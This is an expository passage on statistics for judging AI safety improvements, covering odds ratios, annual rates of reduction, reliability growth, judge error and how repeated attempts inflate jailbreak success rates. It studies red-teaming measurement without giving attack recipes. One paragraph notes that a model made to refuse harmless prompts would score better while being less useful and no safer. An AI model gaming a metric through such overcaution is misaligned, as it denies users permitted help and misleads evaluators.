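Odds ratios also behave strangely when testers combine groups of prompts. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of hard prompts, which fail 80% of the time, and easy prompts, which fail 20% of the time. An update then has an odds ratio of 0.25 in each group:

| | Before | After | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 80% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 30 points |
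| Easy prompts | 20% | 5.9% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 14.1 points |
| All prompts | 50% | 27.9% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 22.1 points |

The odds ratio is 0.25 in each half of the test but 0.39 when the halves are pooled, even though the mix of prompts did not change and there was no sampling error. Colnet and colleagues call a measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is always a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The odds ratio is non-collapsible, since any weighted average of 0.25 and 0.25 is 0.25. The absolute reduction is collapsible, with each group weighted by its share of the prompts. The risk ratio is also collapsible, with each group weighted by its share of the original failures, here 80% for the hard prompts and 20% for the easy ones.

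The discrepancy arises because the odds are not proportional to the failure rate. If every prompt had failed 50% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.25 would have lowered the rate to 20%. In the mixed test the average also starts at 50%, but the easy prompts' failure rate falls by only 14 points, so the average ends at 27.9%.

Two developers could therefore make the same improvement on every kind of prompt and still publish different odds ratios, because one tested on prompts of similar difficulty and the other on a mixture. In an invented drug trial that Colnet and colleagues use as an example, the odds ratio is about 0.17 for both women and men, but 0.26 for everyone together. Testers who use odds ratios should calculate them within groups of similar prompts and say what the groups were.

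### The dispute over stable measures

Medical statisticians disagree about which measure changes least when the baseline changes. A trial of blood-pressure treatment that Colnet and colleagues reanalyse shows what is at stake. Patients with mildly raised pressure had a 1.5% risk of a stroke within five years, and those with moderately raised pressure had a 20% risk:

| | Mild | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
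| Absolute reduction in strokes | 0.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Survival ratio | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Odds ratio | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Here the risk ratio is constant, so a doctor could use it to predict the benefit to a patient at either level of risk. One trial can't show that this holds generally.

*Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research* (Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio and convert it into an absolute risk for each patient's baseline. One point in favour of this is that the risk ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the baseline, as *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* points out. A's failure rate could therefore have risen at most 2.5-fold, and B's 50-fold. An odds ratio can be applied to any baseline without predicting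 a rate above 100%. *Likelihood ratio interpretation of the relative risk* goes further and argues that treating the risk ratio as a measure of effect conflicts with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Even if that were right, it would not show that odds ratios are stable from one group of patients to another.

Whether odds ratios are stable across baselines is partly an empirical question. Meta-analyses can help answer it, because they combine trials of the same treatment that usually have different baselines. In *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues objected that Doi and colleagues had not justified their assumption that odds ratios are unrelated to baseline risk. In a second reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), Xiao, Chu and colleagues used 20,198 meta-analyses from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical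 evidence, and concluded that odds ratios are far from stable across baselines. The critics suggest that perhaps no measure, including the risk ratio, is always stable. They recommend modelling the effect and the baseline together, so that readers can see the effect to expect at each baseline.

Other evidence favours the risk ratio for treatments that reduce risk, including a 2002 study by Deeks that Huitfeldt and colleagues find convincing. They also prove a result against the odds ratio, which follows from the same arithmetic as the pooling example. Suppose two groups have the same mixture of switches but different baselines. If the treatment has any effect, the odds ratio can't be the same in each group and in the two combined. So matching groups on whatever makes people respond to a treatment can't guarantee equal odds ratios.

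Colnet and colleagues defend the absolute reduction instead. They prove that it is the only collapsible measure, apart from simple rescalings of it, that can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline both within subgroups and in the whole population. To estimate the absolute reduction in a new population, a researcher needs to adjust only for differences in traits that alter the treatment's effect. Other measures generally require adjusting for everything that affects the outcome and differs between the populations.

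That advantage requires the effect in percentage points to be the same at every baseline. The paper acknowledges that this can't hold when the outcome is a probability, and gives Russian roulette as a counterexample. The assumption plainly fails for A and B, whose baselines are too far apart. The theorem is more useful for combining results from prompts with similar failure rates than for comparing systems as different as these.

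They also show that for each of these measures, one can write a model in which the measure captures the treatment's effect within every subgroup. The logistic model, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes, does this for the odds ratio. Data simulated from a logistic model therefore tend to make the odds ratio look stable, so they are weak evidence about real treatments.

The meta-analytic evidence also has problems. Poole, Shrier and VanderWeele pointed out in 2015 that standard tests for variation between studies detect it better in some measures than in others. A and B show how this can happen. With 1,000 prompts per test, a test would easily detect the difference between absolute reductions of 20 points and 1.2 points. The relative reductions of 50% and 60% are statistically indistinguishable, but only because B had so few failures. An analyst who counted significant differences would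 conclude that the relative reduction was the more stable measure, even though the test had little chance of finding variation in it.

Chance can also create a link between effect and baseline. If the untreated patients in one trial happen to do unusually badly, that trial will have both a high baseline and a large apparent benefit, even if the true benefit is the same everywhere. Cochrane notes that studies with no events give no information about the risk ratio or the odds ratio, so the evidence is weakest for very rare outcomes.

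AI has no equivalent of Cochrane's thousands of comparable trials, but OpenAI's test of its confirmation policy allows a very small check. The odds ratios were 0.32, 0.38 and 0.39 for the three GPT-5.6 models, and 0.88 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra stands out just as it did on relative reduction, so switching to the odds ratio would not have corrected the prediction.

### Differences that disappear on another scale

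The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus raised a related problem in 1978 about memory experiments, in which researchers observe the percentage of items that people recall but want to draw conclusions about the strength of their memories. If one group improves by more percentage points than another, its memory didn't necessarily improve more, because nobody knows how many points correspond to a given change in strength. In many cases, a different scale that keeps all the scores in the same order would make the two improvements equal. Statisticians call this kind of difference a removable interaction.

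Whether A or B improved more depends on the scale. On the logarithm of the failure rate, A fell by 0.69 and B by 0.92. On the log-odds scale, A fell by 0.98 and B by 0.93. The falls are exactly equal on a scale between these two. Because A's range of 40% to 20% does not overlap with B's range of 2% to 0.8%, stretching one part of the scale and compressing the other can always put either system ahead.

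Some comparisons give the same result on any scale that keeps failure rates in order. If one system went from 40% to 10% and another from 30% to 20%, the first improved more on every such scale, because its drop includes the other's entire drop. The result is also the same on every such scale when one system gets better and the other gets worse. Testers could look for these cases first, since they do not require agreement on a measure.

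A's larger absolute reduction is real even if Loftus is right, and if the aim is to count failures avoided, that aim already determines the scale. Loftus's argument applies when someone uses the reductions to claim something less directly observable, for example that A's developer had the better safety method or that the same method works better on weak systems. Anyone making such a claim needs a reason to think that equal distances on the chosen scale represent equal amounts of what the claim is about.

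### Log-odds and item response models in AI research

AI researchers often use log-odds to compare progress on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) with very different failure rates. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) converted the error rates of 1,552 record-breaking results on 435 benchmarks to log-odds and measured how far each new record lowered them. In their fitted model, a typical first improvement lowered the log-odds by about 0.21, enough to take an error rate from 20% to about 17%, or from 2% to about 1.6%. Improvements then shrank by about a third each time the number of records doubled.

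The study's results end in 2021. It also offers little evidence that log-odds are the right scale. Erdil and Sevilla chose log-odds because they needed a scale that suited rates between 0% and 100%, and they tried no alternatives because they wanted to avoid tailoring the model to the data.

Other scales have a theoretical argument behind them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) builds on a simple account in which an answer is correct only if every token in it (a word or piece of a word) is correct. The success rate is then e^(−x), where x is the model's average prediction error per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Halving x takes a roughly fixed multiple of computing power, about 90-fold by one well-known estimate. When errors are rare, x nearly equals the error rate. A's x fell by 56% and B's by 60%, so B is ahead again on this scale. But the account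 describes mistakes on capability tests, and there is no particular reason to expect harmful outputs to follow it. Fogelson and colleagues argue that analysts should choose a metric according to what they value, since the choice can determine whether the gap between cheap and expensive models closes.

Item response models take the log-odds approach down to individual questions. Psychologists developed them for exams in which students answer different questions. In the simplest version, applied to safety, each system has a safety score and each prompt has a difficulty:

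log-odds of failure = difficulty of the prompt − safety of the system

Raising a system's score by one unit then multiplies its odds of failure on every prompt by 0.37. If enough systems have taken overlapping sets of tests, a researcher can estimate all the scores and difficulties together, and so compare two systems that never took the same test. The method also avoids the pooling problem, because it estimates the change within prompts of similar difficulty instead of from the average. On the mixed test described earlier, it would recover the odds ratio of 0.25.

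Fogelson and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ho and co-authors that combined many benchmarks in this way into a single index of model capability. The index rose roughly in step with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. This is some evidence that the scale measures something real about capability, but it doesn't show that a one-unit gain is equally valuable at every level.

The simplest item response model assumes that the same prompts are hard for every system, and that the difference in log-odds between any two systems is the same on every prompt. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) partially checked this in *ProactBench*, which tests whether a chatbot notices needs that a user implies but doesn't state. They plotted the log-odds of success for 16 chatbots against the difficulty of 24 styles of user, such as terse or emotional. If the assumption held exactly, the chatbots'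 lines would be parallel, with a slope of 1. For overall scores the lines were roughly parallel, with a standard deviation in slope of no more than 0.27.

Much of the variation in the percentage-point gaps between models could therefore come from the scale. Two models one unit apart might score 50% and 73% with one style of user, but 90% and 96% with an easier one. The fit was looser for questions that required combining several details from the conversation, where the standard deviation was 0.36.

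A single score may describe safety less well. OpenAI's October 2025 update of GPT-5 had an odds ratio of 0.78 for threatening harassment, 0.69 for non-violent hate and 0.41 for sexual content involving minors, but 1.13 for extremist content, where the model got worse. Unless the spread is due to chance, no single change in a safety score can describe all four results. Changing the scale also can't remove the difference between extremist content and the other three categories, because its failure rate rose while theirs fell.

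## Compound rates of reduction and halving times

System A halved its failure rate in one year, while System B took two years to cut its rate by 60%. The absolute reduction, the relative reduction and the odds ratio don't account for this difference in time. The annual rate of reduction does, because it is the constant percentage reduction per year that would compound to the total relative reduction.

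If a failure rate falls by the same fraction r every year, a baseline of p₀ becomes p₀ × (1 − r) after one year and p₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ after n years. Setting this equal to the later rate, pₙ, and solving for r gives the yearly form:

annual rate of reduction = 1 − (pₙ / p₀)^(1/n)

For B, 0.8% divided by 2% is 0.4. The square root of 0.4 is 0.632, so the rate fell by 36.8% a year.

There is also a continuous form, which assumes that the failure rate falls at every moment in proportion to its current level, as in radioactive decay:

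continuous rate = ln(p₀ / pₙ) / n

The halving time is ln 2, or 0.693, divided by the continuous rate.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly form | 50% | 36.8% |
| Continuous form | 69.3% | 45.8% |
| Halving time | 12 months | about 18 months |

The continuous figure is larger because it applies to a failure rate that keeps shrinking during the year. A reader who mistook A's 69% for a yearly fall would expect A's failure rate to drop from 40% to about 12%, instead of 20%. Both forms always rank systems in the same order, but figures in different forms are not comparable.

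### The choice between failures and successes

The annual rate is the relative reduction adjusted for time, so it also depends on whether the tester counts failures or successes. A's success rate grew by 33% a year and B's by 0.6%. A's annual rate is higher either way, but it is 1.4 times B's for failures and about 55 times B's for successes.

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced this choice when setting breastfeeding targets. Its global target was to raise the share of young infants fed only breast milk from 38% in 2012 to 50% in 2025, but the same proportional increase would take a country at 80% to 105%. WHO's *Tracking Tool* (2021) explains that expert advisers recommended basing country targets on the share of infants not exclusively breastfed, so that countries where this share was larger would have to improve more. The advisers also considered the global target's cut in this share,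 from 62% to 50%, too modest and proposed a 30% cut, or 2.71% a year for 13 years. A country starting at 10% exclusive breastfeeding would then have to reach 37%, and one starting at 80% would have to reach 86%.

### Child mortality

The best-established use of the annual rate of reduction is to track deaths of children under five. In notes to its statistical tables for 2002, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, preferred it to absolute change because countries approach the lower limits of mortality "only with increasing difficulty". A fall of 10 deaths per 1,000 births is a 10% reduction for a country starting at 100 and a 50% reduction for one starting at 20.

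This is a good reason to give more credit for the second fall, but it doesn't show that five times as much is the right amount, because equal percentage reductions don't necessarily take equal effort. Countries with high mortality have tended to have much lower rates of decline, according to *Estimating the Under-Five Mortality Rate Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Time Series Model*, though they also tend to have less money to spend on health.

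UNICEF's *Child survival* puts global under-five mortality at 93.5 deaths per 1,000 births in 1990 and 37.4 in 2024. That is a relative reduction of 60%, the same as System B's, but over 34 years instead of two. The continuous rate of reduction is 2.7% a year, compared with 46% for System B.

The annual rate also shows a slowdown that can't be seen in the 60% figure. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) gives an annual rate of reduction of 3.9% for 2000–2015 and 1.5% for 2015–2024. Mortality would halve in about 18 years at the first rate and about 46 years at the second. The lower starting level can't by itself explain the slowdown, because a constant percentage rate already allows for smaller absolute falls as mortality declines.

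The Millennium Development Goals allowed 25 years, from 1990 to 2015, for their two-thirds cut in child mortality, a target that some commentators considered biased against sub-Saharan Africa, as Lange and Klasen note. The annual rate this required is either 4.3% or 4.4%, depending on the formula:

- yearly form: 1 − (1/3)^(1/25) = 4.3%
- continuous form: ln(3)/25 = 4.4%

Kipp, Blevins and colleagues (2016), in *Factors associated with declining under-five mortality rates from 2000 to 2013*, use the continuous form, which they say matches UNICEF's method, and give 4.4%. WHO's nutrition tool uses the yearly form to calculate the rate needed to reach a target, and that form gives 4.3% here. The difference is trivial at rates this low, but for System A the yearly form gives 50% and the continuous form gives 69%.

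When early progress is slow, the annual reduction needed to meet a target rises. UNICEF's *Progress for Children* (2004) calculated that the world would need reductions of 7.5% a year from 2002 to 2015 to meet the target, up from 4.4% at the outset. The same calculation applies to a developer that promises to cut failures by 90% in three years, which requires a reduction of 54% a year. If failures fall by only 20% in the first year, they must fall by 65% in each of the other two.

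### Choosing the first year

An average rate can hide large changes of pace. According to the World Bank, global child mortality fell by 1.2% a year between 1990 and 1995 but by 3.9% a year between 2005 and 2012. For WHO's African region, Kipp and colleagues give annual declines of 1.3% for 1990–2000, 4.2% for 2000–2013 and 2.9% for the whole period. With continuous rates, the rate for the whole period is the average of the two shorter periods' rates, weighted by their length in years, here (10 × 1.3% + 13 × 4.2%)/23 ≈ 2.9%. An analyst can therefore report 2.9% or 4.2% for the same region and final year, depending on whether the period starts in 1990 or 2000.

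The end date and the region also affect the comparison. The World Bank (2015) put sub-Saharan Africa's rate of reduction for 2000–2015 at about two and a half times its 1990s rate, while the figures in Kipp and colleagues imply more than three times.

A rate based on two endpoints also depends heavily on chance errors in those two results. One alternative is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of all the results:

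ln(failure rate) = a + b × year

The annual rate of reduction is then 1 − e^b. WHO uses this regression to estimate the current pace for most of its nutrition measures. For breastfeeding, where survey results fluctuate a lot, it gives no current rate for countries with only two data points, because projections from two points were often unrealistic.

Suppose a tester measures a system's failure rate once a year and gets 12%, 20%, 14%, 10% and 8%. The annual rate depends on which result the tester treats as the baseline:

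| First result used | Endpoints only | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 (12%) | 9.6% | 14.0% |
| Year 1 (20%) | 26.3% | 26.5% |
| Year 2 (14%) | 24.4% | 24.4% |

Starting in year 1 instead of year 0 reduces the halving time calculated from endpoints from 6.8 years to 2.3. Fitting a regression reduces the jump between the first two rows, but the rate of reduction still nearly doubles. A developer who wants to show fast progress therefore has a reason to start with the bad release in year 1. Choosing the period before seeing the results would prevent this, and publishing the whole series would let readers check for it.

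UNICEF fits a smooth trend to all the surveys and registration data that meet its standards, so a single odd result has less effect on its figures. A tester with one result per release lacks that protection. With 1,000 prompts per test, sampling error means A's annual rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 57%, and B's from about 5% to 58%. B's halving time could therefore be between 10 months and nearly 14 years, so the data do not firmly establish that A improved faster.

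### Other shapes of decline

An annual rate calculated from two results describes the past. Using it as a forecast assumes that the same percentage fall will continue. At 50% a year, A would go from 20% to 1% in a little over four years, but its two results fit other patterns equally well:

| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage fall | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
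| Straight line, stopping at zero | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Decline towards a floor of 10% | 40% | 20% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| One fix, then no change | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Power law in cumulative use | 40% | 20% | 15.1% | 12.6% |

When a failure rate falls by the same number of percentage points each year, its annual rate of reduction rises. A system whose failure rate goes from 40% to 30%, 20% and then 10% in successive years has annual reductions of 25%, 33% and 50%.

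A floor under the measured failure rate makes steady improvement look as if it is slowing. Suppose the judge mislabels acceptable answers to 10% of the prompts, so those prompts always count as failures. If the measured rate starts at 40% and each year's work removes two thirds of the remaining real failures, the measured rate falls by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 17% in the third.

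The fourth pattern resembles what happens between releases, when the model stays the same. Progress then comes in steps, and the annual rate depends on how the test dates fall around the releases. Two tests on either side of a release can give a very high rate, while two tests of the same release should give about zero. For example, OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in poor responses to conversations about self-harm between the version of 15 August 2025 and the October update. If we take the interval as two months, that is an annual rate of 99.8%, which assumes six such updates in a row and is unlikely to happen. For changes over a few months, it's better to report the reduction per release along with the dates.

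### Reliability growth

The last row of the table comes from reliability engineering, where engineers measure progress against the amount of testing or use instead of calendar time. They run a machine until it fails, find the cause, fix it and test again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems, explains that the early gains are usually largest because common faults tend to show up first, and fixing them removes more failures than fixing rare ones.

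In 1964, Duane reported a regular pattern in tests of aircraft equipment, which included generators and a jet engine, according to the reliability engineering society SaRS. On logarithmic scales, the cumulative failure rate fell in a straight line as test time accumulated:

N(T)/T = k × T^(−α)

Here N(T) is the number of failures up to cumulative test time T, k is a constant and α measures how fast reliability grows. In *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, the NASA engineer Jones (2022) puts α at 0.2 to 0.6 in most cases. At those values, each doubling of test time cuts the cumulative failure rate by 13% to 34%. Halving the rate takes about 32 times as much test time if α is 0.2 and about three times as much if α is 0.6.

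Crow turned Duane's observation into a statistical model, which the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised. In this Crow-AMSAA model, the current failure rate is

λ(T) = μβT^(β − 1)

where μ sets the scale and β is equal to 1 − α. Reliability improves if β is below 1 and worsens if β is above 1.

For an AI system, T could be the cumulative number of requests. The table assumes that A had handled one million requests at the start and handled three million more each year, and that α is 0.5. Its cumulative requests quadruple in the first year, which halves the failure rate, but grow by only 75% in the second.

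If cumulative use doubles every year, however, the failure rate in the same model falls by a constant 29% a year. Once yearly use levels off, the annual reduction shrinks to 18% and then 13%, even if the developer learns as much as before from each request. A steady annual reduction may therefore reflect rapid growth in the number of users, and a slowdown may mean only that this growth has ended.

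This reasoning assumes that someone notices the failures and fixes their causes. Even after a hundred million requests, a developer learns nothing about harmful replies that nobody detects. The National Research Council's panel had a similar worry about machines, because time on test is often a poor predictor of their reliability.

Cumulative rates can also mislead. If a system fails on 10% of its first 1,000 requests and 1% of all later ones, its cumulative failure rate is 5.5% after 2,000 requests and 1.9% after 10,000. The cumulative rate keeps falling long after improvement has stopped, because the early failures are averaged over more and more requests.

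Jones objects to the Duane and Crow models partly for this reason, and argues that reliability growth usually ends at a constant failure rate. Jones's *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* examines 14 sets of failure data, most of them from military handbooks. Nine fitted an early decline followed by a constant rate, and four showed no improvement. In the ten sets with some improvement, the final cumulative failure rate averaged 17% of the initial one.

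This is only moderate evidence for a floor. Before fitting each curve, Jones subtracted the last recorded cumulative rate from the whole series, so the remainder had to end at zero whether or not the failure rate had levelled off. But the choice of model greatly affects forecasts. Crow's example contains 56 failures, and Duane's formula fits it with an α of 0.283. At ten times the length of the portion Jones tabulates, that fit predicts a cumulative rate of about 0.06 failures per unit of time, while Jones's constant-rate version predicts about 0.135.

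The National Research Council's panel accepted reliability-growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It did not support using them for forecasts without thorough validation, and it expected validation to regularly show that the models cannot predict beyond the very near future. It also noted that under the power law, reliability improves continuously, even while nobody is changing the design. In an alternative model, the failure rate falls only when engineers remove a fault, which is closer to how AI developers release new versions. The software company ReliaSoft describes Crow-AMSAA as a model for tracking progress within one phase of testing, not across several.

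### Rates over successive AI releases

A tester needs results from at least three releases, on the same prompts and with the same judge, to check whether an AI system's failure rate falls by a constant percentage. AI has no standard series of this kind to compare with UNICEF's, and the results discussed above do not provide one. OpenAI's mental-health figures cover GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-5, but clinicians made one comparison and an automated judge made the other. Its confirmation-policy test covered four models, but three are from the same generation, GPT-5.6.

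The closest candidate for calculating an annual rate of reduction is OpenAI's research on ChatGPT traffic, which includes models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its figures are evidence against using a single annual rate, because failure rates on the chosen prompts and in ordinary use sometimes moved in opposite directions between releases. The rate of reduction would depend on the category and on which failure rate the analyst used, and in some cases it would be negative.

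An analyst might be able to assemble longer series from developers' safety reports, but would have to confirm that the prompts, judge and safeguards stayed the same in each one. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists system cards, addenda and updates as separate documents, including an addendum for a single October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna. Developers also have reason to replace a test once their models nearly pass it, which ends the series just when it could show whether progress was slowing.

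Even three comparable results would be a weak test of whether the failure rate falls by a constant percentage. If A's first two results were 40% and 20%, that pattern would make the third 10%. With 1,000 prompts per test, sampling error alone could put the third result between about 7% and 14%, which includes the 13.3% expected if the failure rate had a floor.

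## Whether two test results measure the same failure rate

System A's fall from 40% to 20% is an improvement only if both tests measured the same thing. The calculations above assumed equally difficult prompts and an equally strict judge at each date. Real tests often differ in both respects, and in how many chances a system has to fail. Even when the test stays the same, a judge's mistakes can reverse the ranking of A and B.

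### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, ask when it is meaningful to compare two attack success rates. Since each rate estimates an underlying probability, the tester first has to say which one. That means specifying:

- what counts as a success, as an ideal judge would decide it
- the population of harmful requests that the test prompts represent
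- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can change
- how the results of several attempts at one request become a single result.

They then give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which requires each test to measure its own probability accurately. A trial that recorded some living patients as dead would fail this condition. A larger test would not fix either problem, because neither is a sampling error.

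Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, on the same model. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and succeeded if the best one passed, while the second generated one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed.

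Chouldechova and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition without any jailbreak. They sent each of 160 prompts from another study 50 times to Llama 2 7B. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In the original study, the success rate on this model was 31% with a single response to each prompt, and most of the jailbreaks scored below 60% with about 50 attempts. The figures are only roughly comparable because the judges were not identical and the repeated test used a setting that makes responses unusually random.

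The same 160 prompts illustrate poor measurement validity. Depending on the model in the original study, 31% to 52% of the prompts "succeeded" unmodified at the first attempt, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. Many of these prompts were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not break it in two.

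Harmless prompts that the judge counts as failures when answered can hide real improvement. Suppose they make up 30% of B's test and B always answers them. If B's failure rate on the remaining prompts falls from 2% to 0.8%, the measured rate falls from 31.4% to 30.6%, a relative reduction of under 3%. The developer could lower the measured rate much faster by making B refuse the harmless prompts, which would make B less useful and no safer.

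### How the number of attempts changes measured improvement

If attempts are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Many tests count a prompt as a failure if any attempt at it fails. The result for A and B then depends heavily on K:

| Attempts per prompt | System A | Relative reduction | System B | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
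| 1 | 40% → 20% | 50% | 2% → 0.8% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% → 67% | 27% | 9.6% → 3.9% | 59% |
| 50 | about 100% → about 100% | about 0% | 64% → 33% | 48% |

With 50 attempts per prompt, A appears not to have improved, although its failure rate per attempt has halved. B now also has the larger absolute reduction, about 31 percentage points, and the higher annual rate of reduction. A led on both measures when each prompt had one attempt.

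A test can reasonably use one attempt, to represent an ordinary user who asks once, or 50, to represent someone determined to get an answer. But a tester who uses one attempt this year and five next year will probably record a higher failure rate even if the system is no worse.

Testing each request only once can miss failures that appear over repeated attempts. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and scored the responses with three automated judges. With one attempt per request, the failure rate was 0% according to all three. With 100 attempts, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% according to an informal manual review.

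They also compared two jailbreaks on another small model, Vicuna. When the first could use up to 25 responses and the second only one, their success rates were 64% and 32%. When both could use up to five, the rates were 16% and 66%. This change also reduced the first method's separate lines of search from five to one, so the number of responses can't explain the whole reversal.

### Why real attempts are not independent

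The formula works for a single prompt with a fixed chance of failure. It can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many prompts, because some prompts are much more likely to cause failures than others. A 2% failure rate per attempt is compatible with very different results after 50 attempts:

| How B's 2% arises | Failure rate after 50 attempts | Relative reduction if 2% becomes 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
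| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 64% → 33% | 48% |
| Half the prompts fail 4% of the time, half never fail | 44% → 28% | 36% |
| One prompt in 50 always fails, the rest never fail | 2% → 0.8% | 60% |

In the last row, the second attempt always has the same result as the first, so repeating a prompt achieves nothing. Real systems usually fall between these patterns. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models the unknown chance of success with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, instead of assuming one known rate.

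The spread of success rates across prompts can change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for 49 attempts rose as temperature increased. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

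The chance of success can also rise from one attempt to the next, because an attacker can change the request in response to each refusal. For these reasons, a tester can't calculate the failure rate after 50 attempts from the average failure rate per attempt, and has to measure it.

### How judge error changes measured improvement

Suppose p is the true failure rate, t is the share of true failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The expected result of the test is

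observed rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs sounds fairly good. Applied to A and B, it gives these averages:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 40% → 20% | 2% → 0.8% |
| Failures caught per 1,000 outputs | 360 → 180 | 18 → 7.2 |
| Harmless outputs flagged per 1,000 | 6 → 8 | 9.8 → 9.9 |
| Observed failure rate | 36.6% → 18.8% | 2.8% → 1.7% |
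| True relative reduction | 50% | 60% |
| Observed relative reduction | 48.6% | 38.4% |

The ranking reverses even though the judge was equally strict with both systems at both dates. False alarms distort B's results more because nearly all its outputs are harmless, so even a 1% rate of false alarms produces about ten flags per 1,000 outputs. That number hardly changes as B improves, and by the second test more than half of B's flagged outputs are false alarms.

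Missed failures distort the relative reductions much less than false alarms do here. If the judge made no false alarms, t would cancel out of the relative reduction, and B's would be measured as 60% even if the judge caught only half of the failures. Judge error multiplies both absolute reductions by the same factor, t − f, which is 0.89 here, so A's absolute reduction is still about 17 times B's.

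The two kinds of error also push the observed rate in opposite directions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. With the error rates used here, the errors cancel at a true failure rate of about 9%. B's true rate is below that and A's is above it, so the test makes B look worse than it is and A look better.

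False alarms matter much more when a test makes repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each response would wrongly count 39.5% of prompts as failures after 50 attempts, even if the system never failed. With the judge in the table, B's measured failure rate after 50 attempts would be 76% before the improvement and 58% after it, assuming independent attempts and errors. A true 60% reduction in the failure rate per attempt would appear as a reduction of about 23%.

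### Correcting for known error rates

If t and f are known, the tester can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

For B's baseline this gives (2.78% − 1%) / 0.89 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To use it for AI, the tester has people label a sample of outputs, then compares the judge's labels with the human labels to estimate t and f.

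The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, so that t is greater than f. When t and f are close, the denominator is near zero and small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. Lee and colleagues give an example with a judge that makes one kind of error 10% of the time and the other 30%. When that judge scores 30% of answers as correct, it takes about 200 human-labelled examples to narrow the estimate to a range of 10 percentage points, which is five times B's baseline.

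Even with a good judge, correcting a low failure rate requires a very accurate estimate of f. If people check 1,000 harmless outputs and find that the judge flagged ten, the true f could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At the low end of that range, B's corrected relative reduction is 47%, but at the high end its corrected later failure rate is below zero, which is impossible. A's corrected reduction stays between 49% and 51% across the same range, so the method works well for A but leaves B's improvement very uncertain.

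The correction can't help if the judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% places no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the outputs independently, because a judge that misses every failure would also report 0%.

Some researchers use a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed failures. Precision also changes with the failure rate. For B it falls from 65% at the baseline to 42% at the second test, even though the judge is the same. If a tester measured precision once and applied it to both dates, it would cancel out of the relative reduction, leaving the wrong figure of 38%.

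Estimating t and f once and using them for every system avoids the expense of checking outputs from each one. Lee and colleagues show that this correction remains unbiased when the test data differ from the labelled data. However, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that reuse is safe only if the judge makes the same errors on every model. In Fiedler's example, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from a standard test, but one judge's raw labels put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

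Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relied more on the human labels, got the direction right but made the gap about three times too large. This case was unusually bad because the judge was barely better than guessing on one model. The case concerns correct answers rather than harmful ones, but the same formula applies to both.

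### Evidence that judges err unevenly

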